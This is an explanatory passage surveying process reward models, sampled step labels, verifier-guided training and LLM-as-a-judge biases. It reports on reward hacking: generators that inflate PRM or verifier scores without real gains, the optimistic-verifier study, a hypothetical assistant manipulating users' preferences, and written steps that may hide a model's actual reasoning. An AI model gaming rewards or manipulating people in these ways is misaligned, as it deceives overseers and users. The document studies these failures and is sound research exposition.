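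Multiplying the probabilities makes sense because labeling stopped at the first error, so the PRM learned to judge each step only after earlier steps that a labeler had let pass. Each probability therefore estimates the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, and by the chain rule of probability the product estimates the chance that the whole solution is right. Multiplying would be a mistake with the labels of Uesato and colleagues, which cover all the steps so far, because the score after the last step already refers to the whole solution and a product would count an early error again at every later step.

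Multiplying step scores penalises longer solutions. A solution with 20 steps at 0.98 each scores 0.67 and ranks below one with two steps at 0.9 each, which scores 0.81, even though every step in the longer solution has a higher score. Using the lowest step score instead would reverse the order. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Lightman and colleagues found that the minimum did almost as well as the product, and *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found only marginal differences between the product, the minimum, the average and the last step's score.

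Using step scores before a solution is finished can make results worse. When Uesato and colleagues kept the best of 96 candidates at every step, instead of choosing among 96 finished solutions, final-answer error rose by about 1 percentage point with the PRM and 3 with the ORM. The candidates were too similar, and often all 96 made the same mistake, so the PRM had no good step to choose.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

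For the main test, Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. The PRM's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM led at every sample size, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Majority voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, but the PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved in only a few percent of its attempts.

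These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the team tried to build the strongest model of each kind and used different training sets to do it. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the PRM. The PRM's solutions were hand-picked for difficulty and mostly wrong, which would have made them a poor training set for an ORM. The ORM's labels also counted every lucky solution like A as correct. The 5.8-point gap could therefore come from the step labels, the choice of solutions, the false positives or a mixture of these.

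Labeling everything again by hand would have cost too much, so the team used its large PRM as a stand-in for the human labelers. It sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a smaller generator and trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions. Only the labels differed:

- step labels from the large PRM
- a verdict from the large PRM on each whole solution
- a check of the final answer

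The models trained on step labels were best at choosing solutions at every amount of data, followed by those trained on the large PRM's whole-solution verdicts, then those trained on final-answer checks. Whole-solution verdicts worked better than final-answer checks because the large PRM can reject a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. Step labels worked better still because they also locate the error. Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution verdicts the fairer baseline because lucky answers may be a bigger problem in MATH than elsewhere, but they leave the choice to the reader.

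This is much better evidence for step labels than the headline result is, but the large PRM supplied the labels, so the small reward models may have learned its errors. The test didn't depend on the large PRM, though, since it measured how often the chosen solution had the right final answer.

In the same small-scale setting, labeling convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions chosen at random. Retraining the model that selects these answers, as the team had done while collecting PRM800K, brought no further gain. The retraining was unstable, and the team couldn't find out why.

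Another test used 234 questions from science and math exams published after the team assembled the data for the models' initial training. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
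| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on all four exams, so its success on MATH probably did not depend on problems the models had already seen. The ORM did worse than majority voting on the three AP exams, which are for high-school students taking college-level courses. It beat majority voting overall only because of its results on the AMC, a math competition closer to the training problems. Each exam had only 45 to 84 questions, so the individual scores are rough, but they suggest that the ORM's skill carried over less well to new subjects.

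### Why the two teams disagree about final answers

The DeepMind team's PRM barely improved on its ORM. Selecting among samples from the generator trained on written solutions gave a final-answer error of 14.1% with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. For generators also trained against the reward models, the ORM did slightly better, at 12.7% against 12.9%.

Lightman and colleagues say they used a more capable model, harder problems and many more step labels than the DeepMind team. They attribute the conflicting results to the number of labels. In their small-scale experiment, a PRM trained on a few step-labeled solutions performed about as well as an ORM trained on many solutions, which is roughly the comparison the DeepMind team made. With equal amounts of data, the PRM performed better. The experiment also showed that step labels can help without a very large model.

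It didn't rule out problem difficulty as an explanation, because all the training problems came from MATH. There is good reason to think difficulty matters. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so learning where a solution went wrong adds much more than learning that it is wrong. GSM8K solutions are short and mostly simple arithmetic, so there are fewer places where an error could be. The DeepMind team had also started its PRM from the weights of its trained ORM, because it had so few human labels. Two models with that much shared training would probably behave alike on any dataset.

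### The case for oversight

Both teams also had safety reasons for supervising steps, and both cite an argument from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought. Developers can't wait for the outcome of a 30-year forecast or a policy decision before they reward a model, but people can judge the reasoning now. When developers reward outcomes, they reward a measurement, and corrupting the measurement may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the task. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that changes what its users want so that they become easier to satisfy. If people reward each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for a later change in the users' preferences.

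Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI argue that step feedback locates errors precisely and directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, so a model trained on it is more likely to reason in ways people can follow. A safety method that makes models worse imposes an "alignment tax", and competition pushes developers to avoid such methods. Ought had warned of this pressure and conceded that end-to-end training can almost always improve any single metric. Because the PRM picked more right answers than the ORM, Lightman and colleagues describe the tax as negative, at least in math.

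The experiments support only part of this argument. In its announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI writes that it trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". But the reported gains come from using a PRM to choose among finished solutions, not from training the generator against it. These gains don't show that a generator rewarded by the PRM would reason more honestly, or that it wouldn't learn to write bad steps that the PRM scores highly.

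The PRM did accept some wrong steps. In one solution, two people exchange balls of five colors, and the generator counted five ways for them to swap balls of the same color. There are ten, because the second person has two balls of the matching color to choose from. The step seems plausible, and the PRM accepted it. Labelers who read quickly might accept it too, and a PRM trained on their labels would learn to accept similar errors.

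Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. Most of the computation happens inside the network, and a model could write acceptable steps for a conclusion it reached in another way. They consider this especially important where a model might deceive. Step supervision also requires more expertise than outcome supervision. Measurements of power use and chip area are enough to reward a good chip layout, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

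Even an accurate step score explains little about what is wrong with a step. Under OpenAI's instructions, annotators give the same negative label to a false claim, an irrelevant remark and a true statement that needs pencil and paper to check, so a reader can't tell from a low score which of these the step is. For the claim that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, the label marks the right step but doesn't include the correct factorisation, 2⁶ × 5⁵. The DeepMind team at first asked its annotators to correct each faulty step. It stopped because the task was hard to specify, and because it could easily measure whether two annotators had marked the same step but not whether their corrections were equally good.

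## Math-Shepherd and step labels obtained by sampling

Human step labels like those in PRM800K are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced step labels without human annotators, using only problems with known answers and a language model that could finish a partial solution. Its labels also differ in meaning from human labels, because the paper defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and a step can have or lack that potential whether it is true or false.

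### How sampling labels a step

The method cuts a solution off after the step in question and gives the opening to a language model called the completer, which writes N different endings. A program then compares each final answer with the key. If c of the N endings are right, the step can get either of two labels:

- soft label = c / N
- hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 if c is 0

Suppose a solution to the pens problem begins "4 × 3 = 14", and 2 of 8 endings reach $8. The completer might redo the multiplication in one of them and make a second mistake that cancels the first in the other, as in Solution A. The soft label is 2/8, or 0.25, and the hard label is 1 even though the step is false. On difficult problems, a correct step can get 0 because the completer can't finish the solution from there.

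More endings make the soft label more precise but can make the hard label less accurate. If the completer recovers from a bad step a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one ending is right is 68% with four endings (1 − 0.75⁴) and 90% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four endings and got worse beyond that, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. They still trained on hard labels, from eight endings per step, because these work with standard training code and the choice of label made little difference to the PRM. The 86% figure doesn't cover harder problems, and the completer that labeled the training data had only 7 billion parameters.

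The resulting dataset covers about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. When a PRM trained on such labels chose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter generator, it was right on 44.5% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. But there were about four times as many sampled labels, and they came from solutions much more like the ones the PRM had to rank, so the result doesn't show that the sampled labels were more accurate.

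Labeling a ten-step solution takes up to 80 sampled endings if each step gets eight. *SCAN* (2025) treats this computation and the noise in the labels as the two main problems.

### Correct steps and promising steps

A PRM trained on human labels predicts whether a step is correct, while one trained on soft labels predicts how often the completer will succeed from that point, which makes it a value model. Hard labels lead to higher predictions, because the PRM then estimates the chance that at least one of eight endings succeeds. For the bad multiplication above, that chance is 0.90 if the success rate is 0.25.

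The GSM8K verifier, trained only on final answers, was also a value function, and Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) prove in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that training on such labels produces one in general. A final-answer label is in effect a soft label based on a single ending. Using eight endings gives a much steadier estimate of the same quantity (at a success rate of 0.25, the standard deviation falls from 0.43 to 0.15). A Math-Shepherd PRM is therefore closer in what it predicts to an ORM than to a PRM trained on PRM800K.

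Yu and colleagues argue that a search should judge partial solutions by their chance of future success. In their search, the generator proposes several next steps, a scoring model keeps the most promising partial solutions, and the generator continues from those. A correct step can still make the answer unreachable. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step 4 + 6 = 10 is true, but no combination of 10, 1 and 1 makes 24. The step 4 × 6 = 24 is also true, and the player can then finish by multiplying by 1 twice.

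Their experiments support this for the Game of 24. A 7-billion-parameter generator solved 11% of the games on its own and 78.7% when a value model guided it with 20 sampled paths. A PRM trained only on whether steps were correct failed to guide the search. It did much better at choosing among 20 finished attempts, where it solved 60.3% of the games compared with 65.3% for an ORM, so its weakness was specific to unfinished attempts.

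On GSM8K, the two kinds of model guided the search equally well, with about 66% of the sampled paths ending in right answers for either one. The tasks differ in how often a correct step is also useful. Labels for "correct" and for "correct and leading to the right answer" agreed on 98.6% of GSM8K steps but only 56.9% of Game of 24 steps. A model trained on the stricter label did slightly better than both on GSM8K, at 67.4%, but such labels take even more work to collect. Results on school math therefore don't show how much this distinction matters in tasks with many dead ends.

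### How well sampled labels locate errors

Finding where a solution went wrong requires a correctness score, and sampled labels do badly at this. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen models, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model but using different kinds of labels. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. They also had each PRM choose the best of eight solutions to each problem on seven other benchmarks.

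| Step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's sampled labels | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Qwen's sampled labels | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's verdicts on the same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels were best for locating errors, even though they were the fewest. Qwen's sampled labels gave the best results on GSM8K, where a completer can usually finish the problem, but did much worse on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on them found the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones. For the PRM trained on human labels, the figures were 35.7% and 87.3%. One would expect this if the completer sometimes reaches the right answer despite a bad step and often fails after a good one.

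Best-of-8 selection almost reversed the order, although the differences were small and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the test counts a correct answer as a success even when the reasoning is flawed, so a PRM can lose points for rejecting bad reasoning. On the ProcessBench solutions that reach right answers through flawed steps, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in an average of 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Judging PRMs only by best-of-N therefore favors those that behave like ORMs.

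Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, doesn't suit sampled labels, because each score already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last step's score, which they found worked significantly better for PRMs trained on sampled labels. But the last score wouldn't reflect the bad reasoning in Solution A at all. The solution's soft labels would be 0.25 after the multiplication step and 1 after the subtraction step, because it has reached the right answer by then.

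As a remedy, the team kept a solution for training only if the sampled labels and a language model's verdicts agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's verdicts. A larger version of this dataset produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM with an F1 of 73.5, well above the 56.5 from PRM800K. It also picked right answers slightly more often than majority voting. The filter would probably discard Solution A instead of correcting its label, since the language model would flag the multiplication and the sampled hard labels would not.

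### Step scores as training rewards

Wang and colleagues also used their PRM to train generators, rewarding them at the end of every step. This raised the MATH score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with an ORM, which gave a single reward at the end of the solution, raised it to 31.3%. When the PRM then chose among the PRM-trained generator's solutions, it did slightly worse than majority voting (41.1% against 42.3% on MATH-500). Wang and colleagues suspect that the generator had become too strong for a PRM built to assess the generator before this training.

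DeepSeek decided against PRMs for its much larger training run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

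DeepSeek says PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and helping guided search, but found their benefits in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It presents this as one of its own failed attempts, not as proof that the approach can't work, and gives no figures in its discussion of PRMs. It also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, so the objection about reward hacking is not specific to step scores.

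*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, a later design that derives step rewards from final-answer labels and keeps updating the reward model on the generator's latest solutions. This makes retraining part of the process and removes the separate labeling stage, but the step rewards still depend on final answers.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, limit how often the PRM has any influence. Their system samples a group of answers to each problem, as GRPO does, and an automatic checker assesses them:

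- If some answers are right and some wrong, only the checker's rewards count.
- If all are right, the PRM stays off, because the generator can already solve the problem.
- If all are wrong, the PRM supplies the rewards.

Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, which happens often. Before training, the smaller of the two generators in the study got no right answers on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

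When the PRM is on, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The system then normalises the credits within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. For example, a group might contain two wrong solutions to the pens problem. Solution C multiplies correctly and then subtracts wrongly, with invented scores of 0.98 and 0.03. The other begins "4 × 3 = 14" and ends with 6, scoring 0.04 and 0.03. The credits are 1.01 and 0.03 for C, and 0.07 and 0.03 for the other. After normalisation, C's multiplication gets +1.73 and the other three steps get about −0.5 or −0.6, so training reinforces the correct step even though both solutions are wrong. One weakness is that adding up future scores gives early steps more credit in longer solutions, whether or not the extra steps help.

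The next table averages accuracy over six math benchmarks for the generator with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checker only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Checker only (Dr. GRPO, a modified version) | 26.6% |
| PRM's score for the whole solution, always | 10.0% |
| PRM's score for the whole solution, only if all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits, always | 21.7% |
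| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Using the PRM for every reward greatly reduced this generator's accuracy, and restricting it to failed groups recovered nearly all of the loss. Step-by-step credit added only about 1 more point. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for this generator and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the gains are about 3 and 1.6. Most of the 12% comes from the AIME competition, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem out of 30.

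The evidence on reward hacking is stronger. On a set of hard problems, training on the PRM's whole-solution score raised that score while the share of right answers stayed flat, and the wrong answers that scored well tended to be longer. The researchers then rescored the solutions with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which had not been used in training. Solutions from the generator trained on whole-solution scores averaged 0.51 with the PRM used in training and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's. Solutions from VeriGate's generator averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both generators solved almost the same small share of these problems, so VeriGate's better step scores did not bring more right answers.

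VeriGate doesn't resolve DeepSeek's other objections. It treats each block of text between blank lines as a step, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that badly placed breaks can make credit assignment less precise. It still needs a good PRM trained in advance, and they tested it only on math with small models.

### Verifiers that err towards approval

There is no exact standard for the quality of a step in ordinary math solutions, so researchers can't measure precisely how far a PRM misleads a generator. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where such a standard exists. The generator explains the decisions of an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program, which the paper calls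 an oracle, can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing them guarantees the decision regardless of the other features. It is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. The oracle scores an explanation by precision (the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason) and recall (the share of one minimal reason that the explanation covers). It combines these into F1 and penalizes excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose only two features matter. An explanation that cites only those two gets an F1 of 1. One that also cites six irrelevant features has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give both explanations the top score.

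Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of imperfect verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each, while the oracle recorded the true score. They call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average, and pessimistic if it scores them too low. The table shows the main results, with two figures where there were two runs. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

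| Training reward | Tends to err towards | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | – | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | Rejection | 0.865 |
| Policy with one rule missing | Rejection | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random errors, 5% of features | Rejection | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% of features | Rejection | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% of features | Rejection | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | Approval | 0.714 |
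| Checks only recall | Approval | 0.692 |
| Checks only sufficiency | Approval | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier gave a score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. The model had learned to cite more and more features, which this verifier couldn't penalise. The recall-only verifier had the same effect. The decision-only verifier instead soon gave nearly every answer full marks, and 137 of the 150 training updates carried no signal.

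The study relates the loss in true score, compared with exact training, to two measurements:

loss ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error, the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of updates in which the rewards within a group differ. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which gives losses of about 0.22 and 0.09 when s is 0.2 and u is 0.6. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behavior the model can reach, so training moves steadily towards it, while a pessimistic verifier withholds credit from good behavior, which mostly wastes the signal.

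Pessimistic verifiers are not always safe, though. With random errors in 30% of features, the model ended at 0.641, as low as in the worse sufficiency run. Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerates random errors in whole-answer verdicts far better, but when each of ten features has a 15% chance of error, about 80% of explanations contain at least one error.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a verifier's selection error on prepared examples before training against it, and checking whether it is too strict or too lenient. Developers who have to choose should prefer one that is too strict. Rewards for sufficiency or recall also need a precision term, and a reward for the decision alone should not be used to teach explanations. A language-model judge is acceptable if its rankings pass an exact audit, as they did in this study. For a PRM, human step labels like those in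 ProcessBench could replace the oracle in such an audit, though the audit would be less exact.

The numerical fit comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and one family of tasks, and several verifiers had only a single run. A repeat of the experiment used different software and a second small model. The sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and no explanation was found for the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm for a given selection error, by a factor of 3.2 (originally 2.3), with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.5. When the training used 14 real public policies, the task was too easy for any verifier to do measurable harm.

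## MT-Bench and models that choose between two answers

Answer keys and step labels suit math, where people agree on what counts as right. They are little help with a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is usually judged by which version people prefer. Collecting these preferences is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong language model could replace the human judges.

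"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" introduced two sources of questions and votes. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and math, and each question has a follow-up. For example, the chat model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then must rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put the same question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

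### Three ways to ask for a judgment

Zheng and colleagues prompted general chat models, chiefly GPT-4, in three formats:

- In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks A, B or a tie.
- In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives a score from 1 to 10.
- In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a reference answer.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of models grows. Six models make 15 pairs for every question, and 20 models make 190. Single-answer grading needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if developers switch to another judge model. A judge that is given a reference answer and prompted to assess only correctness acts as a verifier, like the chat model that Luo and colleagues used to mark trivia answers.

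### Agreement with people

Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from six models. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie if the two orders gave different results. The table shows how often two verdicts on a first-turn question matched.

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
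|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The study's best-known result, agreement of over 80%, comes from the second row, which leaves out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which can happen when a judge reliably sides with the majority. If 90% of people prefer answer A, a judge that picks A agrees with a random person 90% of the time, while two random people agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

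Agreement also depended on how closely matched the two models that wrote the answers were. It was nearly 100% when one model was much better, but only about 70% when they were close in quality. Developers are usually comparing closely matched models when they test a new version against the previous one.

### Three biases and a weakness at math

In the pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names, then tested whether it did.

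"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing the judge both answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer 75% of the time. Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%, so part of the bias was towards the name "Assistant A". The test is deliberately hard, since two answers from one model are often about equally good.

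"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for verbosity bias, a judge's preference for longer answers, using 23 answers that contained lists. GPT-4 reworded each list, and the reworded copy was added before the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

Self-preference was harder to establish. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is difficult, so the paper left open whether the models are biased toward their own answers.

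GPT-4 was also a poor judge of math problems that it could solve itself. In one problem, a customer's books cost $280, and the two answers it had to judge were $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but wrote their sum as $295 and declared that answer correct. When asked the question separately, it got $280. In 20 verdicts on ten math questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then adding that solution to the prompt as a reference, reduced it to 3.

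The simplest remedy for position bias is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and call inconsistent verdicts a tie, as was done for the agreement figures. Adding three example judgments to the prompt also raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" warns that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

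### What a pairwise verdict means

GPT-4 picked a winner for the bookstore problem even though both answers were wrong. Its arithmetic error made this worse, but a judge that made no mistakes could also have picked $295 as the closer answer. The verdict is only relative, so a tie is ambiguous too, and can mean that both answers are excellent or that both are useless.

One verdict is also weak evidence of which model is better overall. To rank models, researchers collect many verdicts and fit the same Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models, with a strength rᵢ for each chat model instead of a score for each answer. The probability that model i beats model j is again 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

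Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with model B. The strength gap that fits this result is ln(75/25), or 1.10. If B beats C equally often, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The prediction can fail because the formula gives each model a single strength score, so it can't represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

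Comparing two models of similar quality takes many verdicts. If the models are evenly matched, 100 verdicts give a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400. But more verdicts reduce only random error. If the judge favors long answers, the ranking will favor models that write them, however many questions the models answer.

### Training a judge on pairs with a known winner

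The MT-Bench judges had only a prompt as guidance. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges by reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell whether a verdict is right, so they constructed pairs with a known winner. For 5,000 math problems, the losing answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 chat requests, a language model distorted the request, and its answer to the distorted version became the losing answer.

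The judge reasons in writing and then names the better answer. A program gives it a reward of 1 if it names the intended winner and 0 if it doesn't. This is ordinary GRPO with an automatic checker. For the chat pairs, the choice of intended winner depends on the assumption that distorting the request always produces a worse answer.

Training made the larger judge, with 70 billion parameters, better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting which answers people prefer. Its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one answer was objectively correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved by 4 to 5 points on both kinds of pair.

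Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to remove position bias through training. They put both orders of each pair in the training data, and in one version they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders. They also trained a judge that scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, with a reward of 1 if the winner gets the higher score. Order can't affect this judge, but the judge can give both answers the same score. The table shows results for the smaller model on pairs with one correct answer.

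| Judge | Right regardless of order | Verdict depends on order, or scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, pairwise | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, both orders in training | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, reward only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Separate scores | 53.8% | 9.4% |

The larger pairwise judge still changed its verdict in 21.9% of cases when the order of the answers changed. Here, scoring each answer separately was a better way to find the better one than comparing the two side by side.

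### Biases in newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so the results are for models of that time. To measure bias, Soumik made pairs of answers with the same content and subtracted the share of verdicts for one version from the share for the other. An unbiased judge would score 0. "Markdown" here means formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold text.

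| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had the largest effect on most of these judges. This may not be a bias, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. In a small check with 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so the human figure is rough.

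Soumik also calls position bias negligible, with scores of at most 0.04, and suggests that better training has fixed it. The test doesn't support this, because it used pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues' judges already called identical answers a tie in 2023 and showed bias only when the answers differed. In Soumik's own data on real MT-Bench pairs, asking in both orders and counting disagreements as ties raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge. A little of that increase may be random variation between calls, but order evidently still affects many close verdicts.

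The most effective remedy on MT-Bench combined a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging the two answers in both orders. Agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Because these figures count ties, they can be compared with the 66% in the earlier agreement table but not with the 85%.

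Judging each pair in both orders made all five judges worse on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Using both orders produces more ties, which can raise scores on MT-Bench because people called 24% of its pairs a tie, but a tie is always a mistake on LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning without swapping the order worked much better, raising Claude Sonnet 4 from 74.0% to 87.0%.

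Judges are also more accurate in some languages than in others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges were close to chance. The gaps were larger for subjects like psychology and business than for math.

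When the question was in English, most judges preferred an English answer to one in another language, although the prompt told them to disregard language. Earlier researchers had found that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text the model finds predictable, but Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity accounted for only part of the preference for English. In M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual use, language still affected the choice when perplexity was equal, and this effect was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

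### Correcting a judged win rate

Even if developers can't remove a judge's biases, they can measure its error rates and correct the overall result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 1978 formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. To correct a win rate, the formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is how often it picks the new model's answer when people prefer that answer, and its specificity, which is how often it picks the opponent's answer when people prefer that one.

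true win rate = (judged win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the judged win rate is 60%. The corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. In 100 comparisons between equal models, this judge would count 45 of the new model's 50 real wins as wins, along with 15 of its 50 losses. The same errors also understate improvement, so if the true rate rose from 50% to 60%, the judged rate would rise only from 60% to 66%.

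Estimating the error rates requires human labels. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using 10% of the votes to estimate the error rates and the rest to check the result. The correction brought the average bias for six models close to zero, but the 95% confidence intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide on average.

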